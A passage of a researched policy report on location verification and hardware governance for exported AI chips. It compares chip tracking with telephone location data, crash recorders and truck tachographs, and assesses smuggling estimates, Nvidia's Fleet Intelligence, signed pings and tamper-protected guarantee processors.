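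The carriers paid the fines and then challenged them, arguing that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, while two others upheld the fines on Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, reversing the decision that had thrown out AT&T's fine (Roll Call, *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process*, 2026).

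The FCC won partly because the Court held that its penalty orders bind nobody until the Justice Department sues and proves its case to a jury. A company that refuses to pay in the meantime owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. The law already required carriers to protect customers' data at the time they sold it, but the final ruling on the penalties came eight years after the news reports.

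Congress dealt with crash recorders more directly in the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which made the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's authorisation to access the data, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic research that doesn't reveal identities. Signing up for a subscription that describes how the company will use the data can count as consent, so some drivers may agree without noticing. The EU goes further in one respect by banning the storage of data that identify the car or its owner.

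The recorder's design also protects drivers. It keeps a few seconds of data inside the car, and someone usually has to connect a reading tool to retrieve them. Carriers' location data, by contrast, cover millions of people and can be sent anywhere.

If each of N records has the same yearly chance p of exposure, the expected number exposed each year is p × N, whether the records are in N separate cars or in one database. But a thief who breaks into the database gets all N records instead of the one in a single car, so the database is worth far more effort to attack. Its p is therefore likely to be higher unless its owner also spends far more on protecting it.

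A location check on AI chips would create such a database, though a less revealing one, because the check often needs to locate a chip only to within several hundred kilometres, whereas an ambulance crew needs to know the street. Adding landmark servers would catch more smugglers, but it would also make the records more useful to a rival company or foreign government that wanted to know where a customer keeps its chips. Like the crash-recorder law, a chip rule could name who may see the results and for what purpose. It could also set a date for deleting them.

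### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It did not publish evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to gain access.

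Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official, replied in a blog post within days, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". By kill switches he meant controls that can remotely disable a chip without the user's knowledge or consent. He said such controls could do damage in systems including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

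No rule required a location feature at the time, so a proposal was enough to raise the suspicion. But the dispute is weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react. China wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and accusing the leading foreign supplier helps with that whether or not the regulator believes the accusation. Customers in Europe, India or the Gulf have different interests, and nobody seems to have measured how many of them would buy less.

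Nvidia's decision to require cloud companies abroad to use its location software suggests that it doesn't expect location reporting alone to drive customers away. The companies run the software themselves, which makes it easier to accept than a function hidden in the chip.

Buyers of other equipment accept built-in security functions that they can't easily remove, at least when the functions benefit them. The security company Absolute says its software is in the firmware of more than 600 million devices and, once activated, survives a replacement of the hard drive (quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). But customers who activate it want the protection, while a chip buyer would be accepting a check for the US government's benefit.

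Nvidia can't fully prove that its chips contain no backdoor, since an outsider would have to examine all the hardware and firmware. But it could do more to show that a location check is harmless. If every message were unencrypted and had a fixed length, a data-centre operator could watch the traffic and confirm that only the signed reply was leaving through that channel.

### What a timed ping could expose

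The R Street Institute's objection to changing the protected part of a chip has some basis. A location check would put new code in a part of the chip that the owner can't inspect, and that code would have to handle messages from outside. A flaw in it might let an intruder do more than request a signature. If every chip ran the same code, they would all have the flaw.

Supporters reply that a ping-based check reads no customer data, and that the Chip Security Act rules out kill switches. The Athens case supports the first reply. The intruders there could listen to calls because the dormant function they used was designed to copy calls. A function that only signs a random number can't copy a customer's model or prompts, so an intruder who controlled that function alone could obtain only signatures. The remaining worry is that a flaw in the function could give an intruder access to the rest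 of the chip.

Engineers can make such a flaw less likely by keeping the code short, accepting only messages of one length and running the code with few privileges. They can also give the location check its own signing key, because if it shared a key with the chip's attestation reports, a mistake in one function might let somebody forge results for the other.

The ban on kill switches offers less reassurance, because it limits what the law can require, not what the equipment could do. Nvidia can already write new firmware, and a buyer who distrusts the US government will worry about future updates as well as the current one. Enforcement could also have nearly the same effect as a slow kill switch. If a chip that failed a location check stopped receiving software updates, it would keep working but become less useful and less secure each year.

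### Whether timing or design explains the harm

The telephone and vehicle cases differ in when the feature arrived, what it could do and where its data went.

| Feature | How it reached the equipment | What somebody could do with it | Where the data were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping in Athens | Software upgrade to switches in use | Copy live calls | Switches and the intruders' phones |
| Wiretap systems at US carriers | New switches and upgrades to old ones | See information about court-ordered wiretaps | Carriers' networks |
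| US phone location | New phones or network upgrades | Buy customers' locations | Carriers and aggregators |
| Crash recorders | New cars | Read a few seconds of driving data, usually with access to the car | Each car |
| Ping-based check on AI chips (proposed) | Firmware update or new hardware | Learn a chip's rough location | Central servers |

Whether a feature was built in or added later explains little of the harm. The Athens intruders used a function added in a retrofit, but carriers sold location data whether they had put the location feature in new phones or in their networks. Crash recorders came only in new cars, and they are safer because the data stay in the car. There are few cases, and none allows a comparison of the same feature built in and added later, so a modest effect of timing could easily go unnoticed.

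Remote access seems to matter more. A function that lets an outsider listen, read files or shut equipment down gives the same power to anyone who steals control of it, whereas a function that only reports a fact exposes that fact. A ping-based check is therefore much closer to a crash recorder than to a wiretap, except that the chip responds over a network. If a future mandate required chips to count their operations, the counter would also be a reporting function, though its reports would reveal more about the owner's business.

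Dormant code is risky because people who don't use a function have little reason to monitor it. Vodafone had no staff entering wiretap orders and no routine for checking them. AI chips could be in a similar position if makers shipped the hardware for a location check years before any regulator was ready to use it. Shipping it early might still be worthwhile, since fewer old chips would lack the feature. Makers could reduce the risk by requiring a signed command and a restart to turn the function on, and by including its status in the chip's attestation report so that an owner would notice if somebody else had activated it.

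The danger from a central server depends on what the server can do. A landmark server needs only public keys, so an intruder could read the location records or make a smuggled chip appear to pass, but couldn't impersonate a chip or control one. Someone who stole the private key that Nvidia uses to sign firmware could do far more, because chips would accept altered firmware as genuine. That danger already exists, but a location mandate would increase it if it gave more people access to the key or let the maker install updates without the owner's agreement.

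Timing does matter for repairs. A maker can correct a mistake in firmware with an update, but a mistake in a chip's circuits or boot ROM usually lasts as long as the chip, unless firmware can work around it. Updates can also remove an intruder's software by accident. In February 2005 Vodafone upgraded the software on one of its Athens exchanges, which destroyed the illegal software there three weeks before Ericsson reported it.

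Equipment that can be updated stays vulnerable if nobody installs the updates. Salt Typhoon used flaws that were already public, so carriers could probably have fixed at least some of them. Owners of AI chips may also hesitate to install updates, because doing so can interrupt paying work. A location requirement would be safer if the maker put only the signing key and a small signing circuit in hardware and left the rest of the check in firmware, which can be updated. Owners would then need a deadline for installing security fixes, with enough notice to test them first.

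## How are required features evaded, and does building them in help?

Intruders attack a required feature to get someone else's data, while owners evade it to hide something about themselves. Owners can do this in four ways: tampering with the feature, keeping older equipment that the rule exempts, switching to a product that the rule doesn't cover, or leaving the feature alone and failing to report.

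### Tampering with tachographs and logging devices

Truck drivers have a strong motive to tamper. Many earn by the trip or the mile, so a limit on driving hours costs them money, and some employers pressure them to exceed it.

Europe's original tachograph, which truck makers fitted in the factory, recorded data on a paper disc. According to the Maremma e Tirreno Chamber of Commerce's *The tachograph*, inspectors checked 1 million vehicles in 2002 and found about 70,000 frauds or attempted frauds, or 7%. The true rate could be higher or lower, since inspectors tend to stop trucks that look suspicious but also miss some frauds.

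The EU replaced the paper disc with a digital tachograph in new trucks from 2006. This made fraud harder but didn't end it. An impact assessment by the European Commission (2011) listed weak seals, vulnerable encryption, misuse of driver cards and "fraudulent or negligent workshops" as problems. Workshops install and calibrate the devices, so a dishonest one can undermine a good design.

According to a summary published by the European Parliament, a later Commission review found that manipulation made up a growing share of the offences detected at the roadside. The Commission took this as a reason to introduce the smart tachograph quickly. Better-trained inspectors could also have produced the increase.

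The smart tachograph gives inspectors independent evidence, because they can compare its satellite positions with the distance it has logged. Its second version also records where the truck loads and unloads, according to the Council of the EU. Officers can check a passing truck for warning signs by radio and decide whether to stop it. EU law forbids automatic fines based on these readings, so an officer still has to inspect the truck.

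It's hard to say how much fraud smart tachographs have prevented. EU countries must check at least 3% of drivers' working days, but the European Commission complained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024) that they don't supply comparable data. The published totals also mix tachograph fraud with other offences. ROADPOL, a European network of traffic police, reported in *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* that 27% of trucks had violations of some kind in one week of checks. A week of targeted checks described in the European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* found 376 infringements among 368 vehicles, including undeclared work and missing licences.

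The United States let suppliers of electronic logging devices certify their own products, while a European tachograph needs official approval, including a security certificate, before anyone can sell it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration put the self-certified devices on a public list, which grew to several hundred models. The agency could remove a device that turned out not to comply, and it has revoked many, but by then trucking companies were using them. The companies usually had up to 60 days to buy a replacement.

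False logs remain among the violations that US inspectors cite most often, so logging devices haven't ended cheating. In December 2025 the agency announced that its staff would screen applications for signs of fraud before listing a device. In 2026 the annual North American inspection campaign made tampering with logging devices its main focus for drivers.

### Staying on exempt equipment

The US logging rule exempts trucks with engines from before model year 2000, even if the truck itself is newer. An owner can therefore put a rebuilt 1999 engine in a newer truck and keep paper logs. Builders were already selling gliders, which are new truck bodies with old engines. Trade magazines reported that some owner-operators sought out pre-2000 engines as the December 2017 deadline approached.

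This is weak evidence that the exemption raised demand. Glider sales had already climbed from under a thousand a year to about 10,000 by 2015, mainly because the old engines did not have to meet newer emissions rules. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of the logging and emissions rules. Inspectors can easily check an engine's model year, but they have nothing to punish because the driver is obeying the law. Use of the exemption is also limited because manufacturers stopped making those engines more than 25 years ago, and fewer are left to rebuild each year.

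Europe's exemption for trucks that stay in their home country is easier to abuse. An operator could keep the old device and still make an occasional trip abroad, and inspectors can catch this only while the truck is outside its home country.

CALEA's exemption for old switches gave carriers a lawful way to wait until the government paid, and many took it.

A similar trade could develop in older AI chips. If a factory-only rule started at the end of 2026, chips equivalent to about 52 million H100s would never be able to respond to a location check. Other things being equal, smugglers would prefer those chips to new ones. The exempt chips would lose value as newer chips improved, so the exemption would matter most in its first few years. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring a licence to resell an older chip across a border, but they could enforce the requirement only on sales they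 detected.

### Moving to something the rule doesn't cover

Europe's tachograph rules long left out light vans, so a haulier could avoid the rules on drivers' hours by using vans to move goods between countries. The EU closed much of this gap in July 2026 by requiring smart tachographs in vans above 2.5 tonnes used for international freight. Within a week, German officers on one motorway had found three vans without the device and stopped their drivers from continuing, according to Trans.info's *Germany fines first vans without smart tachographs after new rules take effect*.

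Telephone users have moved much further out of the reach of wiretaps. Even after CALEA's 2005 extension, a call between two users of the same app can fall outside the law. A carrier's working wiretap may also deliver only data that the customers have encrypted themselves.

The FBI called this problem "going dark". Its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, told Congress in 2011 that investigators increasingly had legal authority to intercept messages but no practical means of doing so. James Comey, then the FBI's director, made the same argument from 2014. The bureau wanted companies to keep some way of giving investigators readable messages, and in 2016 two senators circulated a draft bill to require this, which Congress didn't enact.

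Critics disputed the size of the problem. In 2014, US courts authorised 3,554 wiretaps, and investigators reported only four in which they encountered encryption they couldn't break. The FBI replied, fairly, that this count misses cases in which investigators didn't apply for a wiretap because they expected it to be useless. But the FBI's own figures were also unreliable. It said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in fiscal 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. Press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000.

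Critics objected mainly on security grounds. In 2015 a group of fifteen cryptographers and computer scientists argued that any way in for the police would create weaknesses that criminals and foreign spies could exploit. The Salt Typhoon break-ins strengthened their case, and in December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, the same technology the FBI had complained about.

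A mandate can lose much of its reach because the market changes. Most people who moved to encrypted apps weren't trying to avoid a wiretap. When WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users in 2016, the criminals among them got the protection without doing anything.

One way Chinese AI developers can do without smuggled American chips is to buy Chinese ones, chiefly Huawei's. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report that argues for tighter controls, says China's chipmaking machines could almost certainly produce millions of high-end processor dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2026. The number of dies is a poor guide to how well the finished chips perform. So far substitution has been limited. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.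 CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

The other way to get around the chip controls is to rent computing power. A Chinese company can use American chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP listed cloud access among the ways China gets around the controls. A location check can't detect this remote use, because the chip is where its licence says it should be.

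BIS (2026) responded with a rule meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure US export rules use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

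The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. A customer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites, though it would struggle to use them for one large training run. Enforcement depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, and a chip's location provides no information about them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

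Chip smugglers mostly rely on false reports, telling the exporter or regulator that the chips are in one place and sending them to another. No location check is compulsory yet, so smugglers have had no required feature to tamper with, and the current scale of smuggling can't show how well a check would resist them.

The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure corresponds to about 466,000 chips, and is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

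Epoch AI reached it by two routes:

- The diversion route starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers discounted this for false or exaggerated allegations and then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of 530,000.
- The resale route multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use middlemen. This gave a median of 700,000.

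The ranges from the two routes overlap substantially, which gives the estimate some support, but the routes aren't independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The diversion route also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the rate were 10%, the same evidence would imply eight times as much smuggling as it would at 80%.

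Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. Prosecutors accuse people linked to Super Micro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation has been proven. In a smaller case that ended in a plea deal, the company Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s.

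Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Super Micro case's average of about $31,000 a chip, the gap would cover roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may be unrelated to AI chips, but smuggling could explain it. Buying restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia.

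Detection hasn't always led to action. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be moving Nvidia chips into China. His public denial was also in 2025.

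The US government has responded with prosecutions and wider licensing. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned buyers. BIS has little money for enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, compared with BIS's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

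### The limits of location checks

CSET concluded that location checks would help by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that "significant shortcomings" limit their net value. Its researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria.

CSET rejected inspections by mail, finding that they fell short on security, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly. They propose that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a US embassy or similar office. A chip already in Shenzhen would be hard to return in time. However, Avellar and Grunewald warn that staff would have to recognise a false serial number or a replica. Both assessments could be right if the method works against ordinary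 resellers but fails against a well-funded network.

According to the R Street Institute, CSET acknowledged that some export-controlled chips lack the protected area they would use for signing, so they can't take part in a secure check. The institute also argues that smugglers could choose sites where the location estimate is ambiguous, such as near a border. This is a serious objection in Seoul and Gdansk, which are close to restricted territory, but it matters less in Malaysia, which is much further from China.

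A more basic threat is that somebody with physical access could extract the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Until such methods work at scale, the best argument for simpler checks is in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. It concedes that firmware is easier to fool than purpose-built hardware, but points out that a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is more persuasive for a big cluster than for a reseller with fifty chips, and it holds only if each chip has to be faked separately.

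### What a missing reply proves

A missing reply shows only that the server received no valid answer in time. The chip may be in China, or it may be in a warehouse, switched off, broken, scrapped or behind a firewall that blocks the message. It could also be doing ordinary work in a data centre whose operator refuses to respond.

Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 exported chips, of which 2,000 have been diverted to China. If 95% of the diverted chips and 5% of the others fail to reply, that is 1,900 diverted chips and 4,900 others, so only 28% of the chips that fail to reply are in China.

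Repeating the check shortens the list of suspect chips. If the list includes only chips that miss three monthly checks in a row, and each failure is independent, about 1,715 diverted chips remain on it, along with about 12 others. But failures among chips that were not diverted often aren't independent, because a chip in storage this month is likely to be there next month. If 980 of those chips are out of use for the whole period, the diverted share of the list falls to about 63%. The list would still be excellent for investigators, but it would be a poor basis for automatic penalties because more than a third of the chips on it would not have been diverted.

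European trucking rules require drivers to account for gaps in their records. A driver's card holds at least 56 days of records, and an unexplained gap is an offence even if nobody can show where the truck was. A chip rule could similarly give the owner of a chip that stops reporting a set time to produce it for inspection or prove its disposal. Enforcing such a rule would require knowing who owns the chip. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands.

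A prompt, valid reply shows that a chip is within a certain distance, assuming nobody has copied its key, but not who is using the chip. Location is also becoming a weaker guide to whether a chip is held legally, because the United States has begun to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the conditions on those sales difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

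### Factory features and the owner's motive

Features built in at the factory appear to be evaded less than those added later, but differences in owners' motives could explain some of the gap. Nobody has reported widespread tampering with 911 location or crash recorders, while cheating is common on US logging devices, which companies mostly added to trucks they already owned.

| Feature | How it reached the equipment | Owner's motive to defeat it | Known evasion |
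|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue tachograph | Factory | Strong | Fraud in about 7% of vehicles checked in 2002 |
| Smart tachograph | Factory and workshop | Strong | Continues, with no comparable rate |
| US logging device | Mostly added later | Strong | False logs and many revoked devices |
| 911 location in the phone | Factory | Almost none | No sign of a problem |
| 911 location in the network | Added later | Almost none | No sign of a problem |
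| Crash recorder | Factory | Weak until a crash | No sign of a widespread problem |

People calling 911 want the ambulance to reach them, so they have little reason to evade being located, whichever method the carrier uses. Drivers may regret having a crash recorder, but usually only after a crash, and few prepare for that in advance. Truck drivers can gain every week from cheating the devices that record their driving hours, and they have cheated both factory-fitted and added ones.

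The table therefore gives little reason to think that factory installation by itself reduces evasion. Official approval before sale, independent evidence such as satellite positions, and inspectors who can stop the truck seem to matter more. A fairer test is possible in Europe, where both truck makers and workshops have been fitting the second version of the smart tachograph. If inspectors recorded whether each device was installed at the factory or in a workshop, they could compare fraud rates for the same device and similar drivers.

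Chip smugglers have a much stronger motive to evade controls than truck drivers do. In Epoch AI's cases, H100s cost about $25,000 each at the maker's price, and one broker's order of 2,400 sold in China for $120 million, or $50,000 each. That is a $60 million markup before the smugglers' expenses. A seller with that much at stake can afford skilled help, so sealing a key into the chip at manufacture should help more than a comparable measure would in a truck.

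Building in a key helps only against tampering. It does nothing about Huawei's chips, rented computing power or chips already sold, and a smuggler can still avoid connecting a new chip to any server that would check it.

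## Which verification features can be added to AI chips already sold?

The owner of a finished AI chip can install software, accept new firmware or let a technician attach another device, but nobody can add circuits to the chip itself. Software is the quickest to add and the easiest for a dishonest owner to defeat. An attached device would be much harder to defeat, but most designs for one have not yet been built. Counting a chip's operations reliably works best with new circuits, so that feature would come too late for any chip in use today.

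### Software that reports a chip's location

The easiest feature to add is a program on the server that holds the chips. It reads each chip's identity, estimates the machine's location and reports both. It needs no change to the chip, and operators can install it on thousands of machines with the tools they already use for other software.

The main example is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025. The headline on Nvidia's blog called it "opt-in" software for managing a data-centre fleet, while the press focused more on smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia was officially offering the software to large cloud companies as a management tool. According to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, Nvidia also stressed that the software contained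 no kill switch.

For most of the next year, Nvidia avoided linking the tool to smuggling. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't discuss whether that could prevent diversion. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises the magazine's report.

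Nvidia changed its position on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs. These providers will use it to show BIS auditors which chips they hold and where. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and it created a chief compliance officer post and a national-security team. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the package as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

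Political pressure probably explains the timing, because Jensen Huang was due to answer questions in Congress the next day. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told senators Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help "detect and prevent chip smuggling", the purpose the company had declined to discuss in October. After the hearings, Nvidia described a framework in which the identity and location of chips must be verifiable, according to *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (EconoTimes, 2026).

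After nearly a year as an option, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the roughly 19.3 million AI chips sold by September 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Sales since then make the true share smaller. The total includes chips from Google, Amazon and other makers, but even if Nvidia had made only half of them, the tool would have covered about 1% of Nvidia's. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, had alone imported more GPUs than the tool covered.

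Owners may have had no reason to hurry. Many large operators probably had their own software for monitoring GPUs, and a company that already knows where its machines are gains little by reporting their location to Nvidia. American trucking companies adopted electronic logging devices far faster, but they faced a deadline and roadside inspections.

The new requirement should raise the number, but Nvidia did not specify whether it applies to GPUs that neoclouds have already bought. It also leaves out cloud companies in the United States and buyers that aren't cloud companies, such as universities that buy servers from resellers. Purchases by universities are one of the ways restricted chips still reach China, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade.

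The software's report is also only as reliable as the machine it runs on, which the owner controls. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security circuits for chips, described one way to cheat. If a machine estimates its location by timing replies from well-known internet servers, then inside a private data centre the owner can set up fake servers that use the same addresses and answer within 5 ms. The machine will then calculate that it is close to the real servers. Best proposes making the servers prove their identity and having a security processor in the chip take the measurements when the chip starts up.

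Software can help an honest company show an auditor, at little cost, that 5,000 GPUs are where its licence says they are, but a smuggler can decline to install the software.

### Firmware that answers signed pings

The ping method is harder to fool because the landmark server times the chip's signed reply. The chip's owner can't change the time that server records by setting up false servers.

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already have most of what they need for this, and Avellar and Grunewald rely on the GPUs' attestation feature to keep the cost low. Transformer reported a successful demonstration on H100s. IAPS encouraged chip designers to start experimenting with such checks as early as 2024.

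A dedicated firmware routine would still help, because signing time counts as distance. Each millisecond of processing adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, so 10 ms of signing would add 1,000 km. That would hardly matter in Brazil, but it would ruin a check in Seoul, where the reply must arrive within 6 ms. A short routine that only signs a random number should be faster than one that assembles a full report on the chip's software. A regulator could also subtract a known signing time, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then move the chip 100 km farther away undetected for each millisecond saved.

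A secret key certified by the maker is hard to add to a chip after sale. Erik Wood of Infineon, a German chipmaker, told Semiconductor Engineering that when his company studied location tracking in 2020, it found that programming and testing the chips in isolated secure rooms would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon decided instead to rely on a cryptographic key that it puts into each chip at the factory, which customers can use to confirm where the chip came from. The extra $3 would be trivial on a $25,000 GPU. An AI chip that left the factory without a usable key can still run location software, but its replies would be much easier to forge.

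Some data centres deliberately have no outside connection, so a landmark server can't reach them. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, who co-founded the security company Caspia Technologies, described a method that might work there. Neighbouring systems ping one another, so if someone removes one, the others detect it. This shows that the machines have stayed together, but not where they are. A thief would have to move the whole group, which is harder to hide than moving one server. The method wouldn't catch a smuggler who diverted an entire shipment before installation, because the machines would still be together.

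Nobody seems to have published a schedule for writing signed-ping firmware. The H100 demonstration and Petrie's view that the update would not be much work suggest that writing it would take months rather than years. Getting owners to install it could take longer.

### Whether Nvidia thinks tracking is feasible

The semiconductor industry has been less optimistic in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

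Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do what the bill asks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), another summary of the interview, reports that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm his account.

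Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral evidence. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, likewise says Nvidia agrees that it can implement location checks in software. Nvidia's later actions are better evidence than either account. It makes foreign customers use software to verify the location of its chips, so it evidently thinks that such software works, at least for customers who cooperate.

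The two sides may also be answering different questions. The bill would accept facility inspections or a company's own attestation in place of ping-based signals, so a company could comply without any new technology. "Infeasible" is therefore hard to defend as a description of the whole bill. "Untested" is a fairer description of pings, because a demonstration on a few H100s with a cooperative operator doesn't show how the method would perform on a million chips, some of whose owners were trying to cheat, or how often it would wrongly flag honest owners. The association also represents many companies, some of which may sell chips without the signing hardware that Nvidia's have.

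### A tamper-protected unit beside the chip

A signed ping shows a chip's rough location but not what the chip is computing. To learn whether a chip is training a large model, a verifier needs a monitor that the chip's owner can't control. James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, which would put a second processor next to the AI chip for this purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews FlexHEG as one of 20 hardware mechanisms.

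1. A manufacturer or technician connects the second processor, called a guarantee processor, so that all instructions and data travelling to or from the AI chip pass through it.
2. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the hardware. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure could destroy the chip.
3. The guarantee processor applies whatever rules the parties have agreed. It might count operations, save a snapshot of the chip's memory, or refuse to connect the chip to others outside an approved group.
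4. It reports the result in a form that an outsider can verify.

The guarantee processor could prove more than a chip's location. If a company declared that a group of chips was only answering customers' questions, the processor could compare the contents of each chip's memory with that declaration and report whether they matched, without giving the verifier the company's code or model. It could also add up operations across a training run without double-counting.

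The guarantee processor sits outside the AI chip, so its designers don't have to wait for a new chip. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing its security on open-source designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which outsiders can inspect. That might partly ease suspicions like those China expressed about Nvidia's H20, but a buyer would still have to trust that the factory had built the published design.

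A FlexHEG unit could also do the simpler job of reporting a chip's location. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest that a secondary processor could do this for existing chips, using the same timing method as a ping. This would help with chips that have no secure place to keep a key. But the unit would have to be inseparable from the chip, or an owner could send the GPU to Shenzhen and leave the unit replying from Malaysia.

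The engineering is difficult because an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs, and a processor that handles all that traffic must keep up or slow the chip down. Ansari found no published work on how large the slowdown would be. Enforcement inside one boundary is easier to protect than enforcement spread across thousands of separate circuits, but an attacker who gets through that boundary defeats all of the enforcement.

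Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. If development takes one or two years, and producing and fitting the units takes about another year, they could be in data centres two to three years after work begins. This is an estimate for a device that nobody has yet made in quantity, and Ansari puts metering designs of this kind in a category that still needs research and lacks working prototypes.

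Even if the estimate is right, the units would arrive late for today's chips. If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips in use when the work began would supply only about 6% of the total three years later. The units would be most useful if designers made them fit the server models due on sale in two years, so they could cover chips sold during the work.

### Finding the chips

Software can be installed on any machine whose owner agrees, but a technician has to visit each server to fit a physical unit. The labour is manageable. If each server with eight GPUs took half a working day, fitting 10 million GPUs would take about 5 million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 people. Operators could do this during other maintenance, and half a day is a tiny part of a server's life.

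Finding the servers is harder, because BIS mostly loses track of chips after export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that in-person inspections are possible but rarely happen.

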